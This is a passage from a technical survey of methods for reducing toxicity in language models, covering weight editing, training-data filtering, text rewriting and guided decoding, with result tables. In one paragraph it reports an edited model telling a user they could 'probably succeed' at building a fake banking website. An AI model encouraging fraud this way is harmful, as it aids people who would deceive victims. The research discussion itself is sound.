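A simpler approach is to delete only the value vectors that promote toxic words. Duan and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 medium and in the smallest of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxicity and ranked the value vectors by how closely they pointed in the classifier's toxic direction. Deleting the top 500 lowered average toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

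Deleting only the value vectors close to the toxic direction can leave toxicity in the model, partly because activations can be negative. A value vector in layer 22 of the Qwen3 model promotes fragments such as "heed" and "stable" when its activation is positive, and obscenities when it is negative. Harmless vectors can also combine into a toxic one. Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 0), and the developer has deleted every vector close to it. The vectors (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1) remain because they are nearly perpendicular to it. If their activations are 2.5 and −2.5, their weighted sum is (1, 0), the toxic direction. Projection prevents this by turning both vectors into (0, 1), so the first coordinate of any combination of them is zero.

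The experiment does not prove that the models rebuild toxicity in exactly this way. GPT-2 medium has about 98,000 value vectors, so deleting 500 leaves more than 99% of them, and many of the remaining vectors may be mildly toxic on their own. Either explanation is a reason to remove a direction from all the vectors rather than delete a few vectors.

Research on DPO supports the same conclusion. In each of four models, Yang and colleagues took the 256 value vectors most aligned with toxicity and set their activations to their post-DPO values, leaving everything else unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts spread across the feed-forward networks.

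### One subspace for every layer

ProFS computes a separate subspace for each layer. In layers that barely distinguish toxic text from harmless text, the toxic part of the difference is weak, so SVD may pick out noise. In the small Qwen3 model, the strongest direction in layers 21 and 22 promotes obscenities, but in layer 27 it promotes "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". Deleting the layer 27 direction would damage the model without making it less toxic.

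GLOSS uses a single subspace for all the layers it edits. This is possible because every layer reads from the same stream and adds to it, so a direction can keep its meaning from one layer to the next. The toxic directions of some neighbouring layers are almost identical, with cosine similarities close to 1. Others differ, so Duan and colleagues combine several directions.

Their other evidence for a shared subspace is weaker than it looks. They took a toxic direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100 and added it to the average representation at the first and last layers. The top tokens changed from harmless ones to obscenities. Each token's score is a dot product, so adding a large multiple of a direction also adds a large multiple of that direction's own scores. A large enough multiple would therefore make obscenities the top tokens at any layer, whether or not that layer uses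 the direction.

GLOSS begins as ProFS does, by extracting several candidate directions from each layer. It then scores each candidate by the share of its most strongly promoted tokens that appear on a list of bad words. If seven of the top ten are on the list, the score is 0.7. It keeps the candidates whose scores are at least one or two standard deviations above the average, depending on the model. It then applies PCA to these candidates and keeps enough components to account for 75% to 80% of their variation. The resulting subspace has between 5 and 14 dimensions. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it has 8 dimensions out of 4,096.

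### GLOSS against other methods

Duan and colleagues compared GLOSS with other methods on six models. The table gives average Detoxify scores on the same provocative prompts. SafeDecoding intervenes while the model generates text and was designed to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. In self-examination, the model rates its own output for harm and generates a new response if the rating is too high.

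| Model | Original | Self-examination | DPO | SafeDecoding | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.275 | 0.368 | 0.359 | 0.277 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.243 | 0.392 | 0.339 | 0.317 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.242 | 0.292 | 0.343 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.322 | 0.296 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.276 | 0.291 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.228 |
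| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.304 | 0.367 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.283 |

On Qwen3-8B, GLOSS reduced measured toxicity by 44% and raised perplexity from 10.6 to 11.4. ProFS and SafeDecoding left more toxicity and raised perplexity further, to 12.5 and 15.0. On all six models, GLOSS had the lowest toxicity score of any method that changes the weights.

GLOSS's lead over ProFS is uneven, and the choice of layers may explain part of it. In Qwen3-14B, the team applied GLOSS from layer 16 onwards but ProFS only from layer 25. In two other models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, they edited the same layers with both methods. GLOSS was clearly better in Llama 3.1 (0.245 against 0.296) and practically tied with ProFS in Gemma 2.

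Self-examination scored slightly better than GLOSS on Qwen3-8B (0.243 against 0.253, where lower is better), and it left perplexity unchanged because it does not change the weights. But it lets the model try again up to three times and then refuses to answer. Refusals count as harmless, so the score depends partly on how often the model refused, which the team does not report. The comparison also omits DExperts, the strongest decoding method in the ProFS study.

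The most useful test in the study is a control that Wang and colleagues lacked. Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace of the same size, at right angles to the toxic one, to see whether any projection would work as well. Toxicity in Qwen3-8B rose slightly, from 0.452 to 0.462, so the drop with GLOSS depends on which directions it removes. Perplexity rose to 13.8, more than with GLOSS. That is surprising for eight random dimensions out of 4,096, and the team does not explain it.

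The list of bad words also affects the results. Without the ranking step, Qwen3-8B had a toxicity of 0.298 and a perplexity of 15.2. Unranked candidates evidently bring in harmless directions that the model needs.

Even with ranking, GLOSS does some damage to the model. One of the team's measures compares what a model writes about a subject with the Wikipedia article on it. Qwen3-14B's score on this measure fell 22% after GLOSS, from 0.486 to 0.378, while its perplexity rose only 5%. Neither study tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Duan and colleagues list larger models as an open question.

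### A subspace made of swearwords

The directions that GLOSS deletes mostly promote obscenities and sexual terms, because the ranking step selects directions by their overlap with a list of bad words. But some also promote ordinary words. One of the two leading directions in Llama 3.1 promotes "male" and "female" along with a word for rape, and one in Gemma 2 promotes "actor" and "biological" along with sexual terms.

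In one published example, the prompt is the start of a news report in which a woman says that a man "shoved his hand". All but one of the original models continue it as an account of groping, and Detoxify gives these continuations toxicity scores between 0.88 and 0.99. After GLOSS, the hand usually goes into a bag or a coat pocket instead. Duan and colleagues present this as a success, but a plain report of a sexual assault is not rude or disrespectful. A model edited this way could be a poor tool for journalists and others who need to write about sexual violence.

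Another prompt begins "I'm sick of all the politically correct". The original Qwen3-8B continues with "crap" and a complaint about people who think they are better than everyone else. This continuation scores 0.955. The edited model continues with "language" instead of the swearword and expresses much the same grievance, complaining about people too afraid of offending others to speak their minds. Its continuation scores 0.091.

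ProFS makes a model less likely to use toxic words in general, but the model can still discuss them when they are relevant to the prompt. When Uppaal and colleagues asked an edited Mistral 7B about the origin of a common obscenity, it used the word freely in its answer.

ProFS also doesn't capture every direction that leads to toxic words. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* applies a further projection to models already edited with ProFS or a similar method, and reduces their remaining toxicity by 8% to 20%. The paper criticises earlier methods for locating toxicity in individual words, but its own subspace is also built largely from vocabulary. It comes from the gradients of toxic words' log-probabilities, which show how to change the final representation to make each word more likely. For a softmax, this gradient is the word's output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all output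 vectors.

### Hate without slurs

A model can demean a group of people in polite language. ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about particular groups, is a standard test of such implicit hate. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary toxicity classifiers do worse on it than on explicit abuse. Detoxify detects implicit hate poorly because, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) points out, it was trained mostly on explicit examples. GLOSS selects its directions with a list of bad words and is then evaluated with a classifier that is most sensitive to bad words. Neither team tested its edited models on ToxiGen or a similar collection, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that implicit toxicity may need a richer signal than their list.

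Uppaal and colleagues give a few examples of prompts with bad intentions and clean language, but these concern crime, not hate. They also come from a model edited with general examples of good and bad answers instead of the toxicity pairs. When asked how to build a fake banking website, the edited model replied that the user can't, then that the user can certainly try and will "probably succeed". The original model replied only that it could not be done.

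Their broader test is more encouraging. They edited Mistral 7B with 500 examples and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, compare the edited model's answers with the original's. In the discriminatory behaviour category, the judge preferred the edited model 82% of the time. But the judge also rated helpfulness and detail, so the figure does not measure how much implicit hate the edit removed.

Such tests are feasible and have been run on other methods. *IF-GUIDE*, which intervenes during training, cut expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 2.2, as measured by a classifier built to detect implicit toxicity. *CausalDetox* (2026) is closer to subspace removal because it also changes a model's internal representations, although in the attention mechanism, which ProFS and GLOSS leave alone. On a collection of implicit hate, its strongest setting reduced Llama 3 8B's toxicity to 0.099, compared with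 0.263 at its gentlest, but perplexity rose from 13 to 78. Vicuna 7B, another open model, reached 0.125 with a perplexity of only 16. Changing a model's representations can thus produce low toxicity scores on hate without slurs, but how much fluency is lost varies greatly between models.

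## Keeping toxic text out of the training data

ProFS and GLOSS repair a model that has already learned to write toxic text. Filtering discards toxic documents before training to try to stop the model from learning to write such text at all.

### The case for filtering

A model learns to predict whatever its corpus contains. Suppose the words "Don't be such an" appear 100 times in a corpus, and "idiot" comes next in 30 of those cases. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of *p*, and all other words together 1 − *p*, its average loss on whether the insult comes next is

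−0.3 ln *p* − 0.7 ln(1 − *p*).

This is lowest when *p* is 0.3, so training pushes the probability of the insult towards its share of the data. If a filter removes 24 of the 30 insulting passages, 6 remain out of 76, and the best value of *p* falls to 0.08, so there is less to suppress after training. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a study from DeepMind, points out that a model trained to minimise its loss on toxic documents will, by design, learn some of the structure of toxic language.

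Supporters of filtering also doubt that a model can forget toxic text it has already learned. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents that Perspective had scored as non-toxic. The model's probability of toxicity fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on harmless prompts, and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones. This was among the best results in their study, but the model still often produced toxic text, and they suggested that toxic examples may be especially hard to unlearn. The DeepMind team therefore proposed filtering at every stage of training instead of only the last.

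Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toxicity of the Commons* that safety work on open models, whose weights anyone can download, must start with the data. They reason that the developer of such a model cannot place a safety filter between it and its users, and so has to build any protection into the model itself.

### Site lists, word lists and classifiers

A site list blocks pages by their web address. Meta used one for Llama 3, as did the makers of FineWeb, a large public corpus. Checking an address takes very little compute, but Arnett and colleagues note that such lists mostly catch pornography and do little about other abuse. They also cite research showing that blocking pornography also removes LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

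GPT-2's training corpus shows how much toxic text a blocklist can miss. OpenAI filtered the corpus with a list of offensive Reddit forums and bad words, but 4.3% of the documents still scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective. Gehman and colleagues found that Reddit users had shared at least 40,000 documents in the corpus on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it banned.

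A word-list filter discards any document that contains a listed word. The makers of C4, a corpus drawn from a 2019 crawl of the web, filtered it this way with a public list of obscenities and slurs. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, a lower share than in GPT-2's corpus because of the word list. That is still about 2.2 million of C4's 365 million documents.

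Word-list filters ignore context, so they remove articles that discuss a slur along with posts that use it as an insult. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of the word "bitch", all of which referred to dogs or other animals. Word lists also miss hatred expressed in polite language. A milder word-list filter, used on the training data for the multilingual model BLOOM, removed a text only if a high proportion of its words were typical of pornographic spam.

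A classifier scores the text itself, so it can take context into account, but it has its own biases. The DeepMind team found that Perspective gave 27.9% of tweets in African American English a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in English typical of white Americans. A filter with that cut-off would discard the African American English tweets nearly twice as often. Gehman and colleagues warned that, because of such bias, filtering with Perspective could make a model worse at handling text by Black authors.

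The developer must also choose a threshold, the toxicity score above which the filter removes a document. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents contains 43 toxic ones. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter might remove 12 documents, 10 of them toxic. It loses 2 non-toxic documents but leaves 33 toxic ones in the corpus. With a threshold of 0.3, it might remove 200 documents, including 40 of the toxic ones, which leaves 3 toxic documents but loses 160 non-toxic ones. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and only a better classifier can reduce both.

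The DeepMind researchers chose thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for their own filtering experiment. They note that moderators should use thresholds of about 0.7 to 0.9, and that the experiment's lower thresholds exclude documents the classifier is unsure about. Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias in Perspective concentrated on high scores, so they may protect less against bias at these lower thresholds.

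### An open pipeline for old books and newspapers

*Toxicity of the Commons* describes a filter that anyone can inspect and rerun. Arnett and colleagues built it for Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of public-domain text, much of it from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. Classifiers trained on modern web text do badly on such material, and scanning errors make their results worse. The one the team tried gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and scored words such as "fear" and "army" too highly.

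Their pipeline has four steps.

1. Human annotators score a few passages from 0 to 3 for each of five problems: racism or hostility to foreigners, bias about gender or sexuality, religious bias, bias about disability, and violence. A score of 3 means that the passage openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.
2. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scores two million passages with a prompt that the team adjusted to match the human scores. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, and Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high or refused.
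3. A small classifier called Celadon learns from about 640,000 of these passages. It scores 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, whereas Llama needs 205 minutes on the same chip.
4. The program adds up Celadon's five scores. It keeps a passage with a total of 3 or less, unless the whole total comes from a single 3. For a lone 3 or a total of 4 to 6, Llama writes a content warning to accompany the passage. For a total of 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage.

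A passage that scores 2 for religious bias and 1 for violence therefore stays as it is. One that scores 3 for racism, 2 for gender bias and 2 for violence has a total of 7, so Llama rewrites it. The team made the thresholds lenient because public-domain text is scarce and they wanted to preserve its historical character. But because the scores are added together, a passage with the maximum score for both racism and violence has a total of only 6, so it stays in the corpus with a warning.

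Celadon's accuracy is hard to judge from the headline figures. Its accuracy for disability bias is 98.5%, but about 98% of the training passages score 0 in this category, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well. Celadon reaches between 70% and 75% in the five categories on a measure that gives more weight to the rare scores. These figures measure its agreement with Llama, not with people, and the team had only 15 human-scored passages to check Llama against. Arnett and colleagues report no test of a language model trained on the filtered corpus, so their work shows how to build an open filter but not how much toxicity it prevents.

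### What filtering did to 28 small models

In an earlier paper, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how filtering affects language models. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, varying the age, sources, quality or toxicity of the training data. To vary toxicity, they filtered C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, research papers and computer code. They tried five Perspective thresholds and the C4 word list. They also tried what they call an inverse filter, training a model on C4 without its *least* toxic documents.

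The table gives the results for C4. The last two columns show the percentage change from the model trained on the full corpus. Recognition means telling toxic text from harmless text after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, harmless prompts | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
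| None | 100% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.35 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 0.65 | 0.30 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 0.55 | 0.20 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Contains a listed word | 79% | 0.75 | 0.32 | −1.8 | not reported |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | 0.88 | 0.50 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

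Filtering made the models less toxic. The strictest filter more than halved the probability of toxicity on harmless prompts, but discarded 39% of the data. Removing only the most toxic 2% made almost no difference, which suggests that the models learned much of their toxicity from documents with moderate toxicity scores.

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to grade the models, the practice that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. The word list is a partial check because it does not depend on Perspective, and filtering with it also reduced toxicity. However, it discarded more data for a similar reduction. On C4, removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.7 reduced toxic output by about as much as the word list did, while discarding 14% of the data instead of 21%. On the Pile, a threshold of 0.5 nearly matched the word list and discarded 19% instead of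 29%.

These shares are not comparable with the 0.6% that the DeepMind team found in C4, partly because Longpre and colleagues used a version of the corpus without the original word filter. That filter removes only 21% of the data, but about 24% of their data scored above 0.5, so the two teams must also have scored or counted the documents differently.

Filtering made models' output less toxic but also made them worse at recognizing toxicity, by an amount that varied between test sets. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the strictest filter lowered the ToxiGen score only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the hardest part of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The inverse filter gave the best recognition on all four test sets, and this result became part of the argument for keeping toxic data.

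Question answering also got worse, even on topics unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models had less data to learn from, but the kind of text removed evidently matters too. In another of their experiments, question answering improved by 1.2% when they removed 27% of C4 with a filter for low-quality text, whereas it declined by 2.0% when they removed 24% with the toxicity filter.

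Filtering out toxic text may hurt question answering partly because it removes books. Longpre and colleagues found that toxic documents tend to be longer and better written than others, and that the books in the Pile score high for both profanity and quality. A toxicity filter can therefore remove good prose along with the abuse. The team trained each model only once, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance, but question answering declined steadily from one filtering threshold to the next.

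### Filtering single tokens

Suppose a 1,000-word news article quotes a 15-word threat. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the threat or throw away 985 useful words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. They were concerned with dangerous knowledge rather than toxicity, and as a safe stand-in for it, they tried to keep models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology.

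They first labelled a sample of tokens as medical or not, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that people can describe. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. Neighbouring tokens with some medical activation also counted, so the label covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just its last word. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

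The model can treat the flagged tokens in two ways. With loss masking, it reads them but does not learn to predict them. If ℓₜ is the loss on token *t*, the training loss becomes

*m*₁ℓ₁ + *m*₂ℓ₂ + … + *m*ₙℓₙ,

where *m* is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. With removal, the program also replaces each flagged token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with medical tokens removed. When whole documents were removed instead, it needed about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. On two medical exams,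 the filtered models did little better than guessing.

The models could also still learn how to respond to medical questions. After training to refuse such questions, the model with tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. This seems to contradict what Longpre and colleagues found about recognition. Rathi and Radford explain that their model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model trained without toxic text has still seen nearly all the words in toxic text, but in other contexts.

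Because of the same difference, token filtering may not work as well for toxicity. The word "catheter" is medical in almost any sentence, but a claim that women are less clever than men contains no toxic word. A token filter would have to recognise the whole claim and mask most of it. We can't infer from the figure of 7,000 how much less toxic a model would become.

### Rewriting toxic passages

Another way to avoid waste is to keep the document and reword the toxic part. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructs a language model to rewrite toxic text without changing its meaning. Instructions alone are unreliable, so the method also trains a small model on toxic text and uses it as a warning signal.

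As the main model writes each word, the program compares its probabilities with those of the toxic model. It converts the distance between the two, δ, into a strength

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)),

which is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. It then picks out the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly over the main one, and lowers each one's logit by α times the size of its logit in the toxic model. Suppose α is 0.4 and a slur has a logit of 2 in the main model and 5 in the toxic one. Its logit falls to 2 − 0.4 × 5 = 0. When α is larger, the program lowers more tokens and lowers each of them further.

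The program writes several versions and chooses between them using Detoxify's toxicity score and a measure of similarity to the original. In the main tests, the two criteria had equal weight. A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 gets ((1 − 0.1) + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A version with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.79, so the program keeps the first.

Shao and colleagues used the method to rewrite a collection of hate speech, then fine-tuned four existing models on the result. They prompted the models with statements from ToxiGen and scored the continuations with Detoxify. The probability of toxicity fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and from 0.59 to 0.16 for Llama 2 7B. Most of the reduction came from the toxic model's signal, since with the instruction alone GPT2-XL fell only to 0.48. GPT2-XL also became less toxic about disability,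 falling from 0.40 to 0.19, although the rewritten text didn't cover that subject.

The models' writing got worse. The perplexity of Llama 2's output, as measured by the original Llama 2, rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the variety of its word pairs fell by half. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.9% to 38.6%. The toxicity figures also call for some caution, because Detoxify both selected the rewritten texts and graded the models, and it is poor at detecting the implicit hate in ToxiGen.

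The experiment shows that a few rewritten texts can make an already trained model less toxic. Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean a pretraining corpus, but all four models had already learned from unfiltered web text. Further training on clean text reduces toxicity anyway, as Gehman and colleagues found with GPT-2. In pretraining, the rewritten passages would be a small part of a vast corpus rather than all the text the model is trained on. The tests therefore don't show whether a model trained from scratch on a rewritten corpus would avoid learning toxicity, or whether it would recognise toxicity.

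Preserving the meaning is also a doubtful aim when the meaning itself is toxic, because a faithful rewrite of a racist claim is still racist, even if it is more polite. Arnett and colleagues found that when a passage expressed only a toxic belief, Llama rewrote it as an argument against that belief. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can weaken sarcasm and emotional force, and they relied mainly on automatic measures to check whether the meaning was preserved.

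### What developers filter today

Filtering for toxicity used to be less common than filtering for quality. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known models released up to early 2023. All had a quality filter, but only four (T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM) had a toxicity filter. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) report in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* that developers usually filtered for toxicity last, after removing low-quality text and duplicates.

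Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most frontier developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing 2024 and 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta. "Basic" filtering could mean anything from blocking a list of pornographic sites to using a strict classifier, and it may target weapons knowledge instead of abuse, so we can infer little from this about how much toxic text today's models learn from.

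A developer may call its training data high-quality without saying whether it removed toxic text. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, describes the 23.8 trillion tokens behind its open model Beam as curated and high-quality. Filtering for quality can even make a model more toxic. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for quality, their models wrote more toxic text than models trained on the unfiltered data.

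## Guiding word choice while the model writes

Most developers start from a model that someone else trained, so they cannot choose its training data, but they can still steer its output. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the program running it can change those probabilities. The program can also discard a finished text and generate another. Researchers call this decoding-time guidance.

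The main attraction of guiding word choice is that it leaves the model unchanged. GLOSS made a model worse at writing about the subjects of Wikipedia articles, and toxicity filters made models worse at answering questions, but a guided model regains all its old abilities when the developer turns the guidance off. The developer can also adjust the strength of the guidance for each use, perhaps high for a homework helper, low for a crime novelist and zero for a moderator who needs examples of abuse. Several of the methods need only the model's output probabilities, so they can work on models whose weights are secret.

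### Sampling several outputs and keeping one

The simplest method samples several continuations without changing the model's word probabilities, scores each with a toxicity classifier and keeps the one with the lowest score. Suppose a model writes a toxic continuation 2.6% of the time, which is roughly GPT-2's rate on harmless prompts if they all carry the same risk. The chance that four independent samples are all toxic is 0.026⁴, or about one in two million. For a prompt that leads to toxic text 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9⁴, or 66%. A variant called rejection sampling keeps sampling until a continuation passes the classifier, which takes ten attempts on average for a prompt like this.

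These sums assume a classifier that never errs. A real one underrates some toxic texts, and choosing the lowest score favours exactly those texts.

Other simple methods ignore context, as word-list filters on training data do, and change the probabilities in the same way every time. A word filter sets the probability of each listed word to zero. Gehman and colleagues tried a softer version called vocabulary shifting. They learned two numbers for each token, one for its association with toxic text and one for harmless text, and used them to raise the logits of harmless tokens.

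### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced a method called PPLM that takes context into account. It starts from Bayes' rule:

*p*(text | harmless) ∝ *p*(text) × *p*(harmless | text).

The language model supplies the first factor on the right, and a small classifier supplies the second. The classifier takes the model's representations as input and can be a single layer with about a thousand parameters.

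As a language model writes, it stores numbers for each earlier token, and its attention layers use them to compute the next token. PPLM changes these stored numbers. For each new token, the program estimates how toxic the text is and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change the numbers to make the text less toxic. It takes a small step in that direction, usually three to ten times. The model then computes new probabilities from the altered numbers, and the program samples a token.

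Left unchecked, these gradient steps lead to nonsense that the classifier scores well. PPLM therefore also penalises changes that move the new probabilities far from the original ones, and samples from a blend of the two distributions. At a strength of zero, PPLM is identical to the original model. PPLM can also rank several finished samples with the same classifier. Dathathri and colleagues tried ranking without the gradient steps, which worked moderately well in some tests and poorly in others.

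PPLM controls topic and sentiment as well as toxicity, but in a later comparison on harmless prompts, it lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity only from 0.527 to 0.520 (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021, *DEXPERTS*). Like PPLM, activation steering changes a model's internal numbers, but it adds a direction instead of following a gradient at every word. *CausalDetox* computes that direction separately for each input.

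### GeDi: reweighting words by Bayes' rule

A classifier could score every possible next word, but it would have to read the text once for each of the tens of thousands of words in the vocabulary. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a second language model as the classifier. They train this guide on labelled text, with a code at the start of each passage that marks it as toxic or harmless. The program then runs the guide twice, once with each code, and gets two probabilities for every candidate word. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

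*P*(harmless | text) = *P*(text | harmless) / [*P*(text | harmless) + *P*(text | toxic)],

where the text includes the candidate word. The program multiplies the main model's probability for the word by this figure raised to a power ω, which sets the strength.

Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both codes. The guide gives an insult a probability of 0.01 under the harmless code and 0.09 under the toxic one, so the text with the insult has a 10% chance of being harmless. A neutral word has probabilities of 0.04 under the harmless code and 0.01 under the toxic one, so the text with that word has an 80% chance. Suppose also that the main model gives both words a probability of 0.3 and ω is 2. The insult's new weight is 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003 and the neutral word's is 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192, which makes the neutral word 64 times as likely as the insult.

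Comparing the two codes also cancels out whatever they share. For example, a guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the comparison doesn't favor the word, and the main model doesn't start writing film reviews.

Krause and colleagues report that GeDi made a large GPT-2 model much less toxic without harming its prose. Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result, with GeDi lowering the probability of toxicity from 0.520 to 0.217 but raising the perplexity of the output from 25 to 60. Krause's team always took the most probable word, with a penalty for repetition, whereas Liu's team sampled, which gives unlikely words more chances to appear.

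### DExperts: adding the difference between two models

DExperts also compares toxic and harmless predictions, but it skips the step of computing a class probability. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and another on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had. They call the first model the anti-expert and the second the expert. If *z* is the main model's logit for a word, and *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are those of the expert and the anti-expert, the new logit is

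*z* + α(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻),

where α is the strength. Take three candidate words, of which the second is toxic, and an α of 1.

| | First word | Second word (toxic) | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's logit | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Expert's logit | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Anti-expert's logit | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| New logit | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability before | 19% | 51% | 31% |
| Probability after | 49% | 2% | 49% |

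The toxic word's probability falls from 51% to 2%. Without the expert, the developer can use the main model in its place, so the new logit is *z* + α(*z* − *z*⁻). The probability then falls only to 19%. The toxic word's logit is high in the anti-expert partly because the word fits the sentence well, and it is high in the main model for the same reason.

Before adding the difference, the program discards words that are unlikely under the main model. This excludes odd words that are likely only under the expert, but it also limits DExperts to words that are likely under the main model. If the main model gives one word a probability of 95%, nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.9 leaves only that word, and the program has to write it however toxic it is.

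The table shows results on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, or 1,000 of them for PPLM. A larger GPT-2 model measured the perplexity of the output. Diversity is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text, so a model that repeats itself scores low.

| Method, applied to GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity of output | Diversity |
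|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

DExperts cut the probability of toxicity by three quarters. Perplexity rose by 27%, and diversity hardly changed. The expert reduced toxicity only slightly when it generated text alone, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. Using the anti-expert without the expert made the text less fluent and more repetitive.

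Human raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2. When they compared pairs of continuations, they judged DExperts to be the less toxic model more often than GPT-2, by 10 percentage points. A single random continuation of a harmless prompt is rarely toxic, so many pairs would have had little toxicity to compare. That may be why the difference looks small beside the fall from 0.520 to 0.128.

DExperts needs little data and little access to the main model. With about 650 toxic comments for the anti-expert and a similar amount of harmless text for the expert, it was about as effective as GeDi, so a developer could build an anti-expert for one community's idea of abuse. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 that they could reach only through OpenAI's service, which returned the 100 most likely words at each step. The probability of toxicity fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

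Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, reduce the extra machinery further. Their method, DetoxiGen, makes the anti-expert out of the main model itself by putting 100 artificial tokens in front of the prompt and training only their embeddings, on toxic comments. It then subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

new probability = *P* + α(*P* − *P*toxic),

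with any negative result set to zero. In the three-word example, the anti-expert gives the toxic word 82%, so an α of 5 takes it from 51% to zero.

DetoxiGen reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.254 and a perplexity of 27.5 on GPT-2 Large, both better than DExperts. However, Niu and colleagues copied the DExperts figures from the 2021 paper, and Perspective's scores had fallen since then, so part of DetoxiGen's lead may come from the change in scoring. Their test of different strengths is more reliable evidence because it compares the method only with itself. Raising α from 1 to 5 lowered toxicity from 0.311 to 0.258. Raising it to 9 brought no further reduction, and perplexity kept rising.

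### Reward-guided decoding

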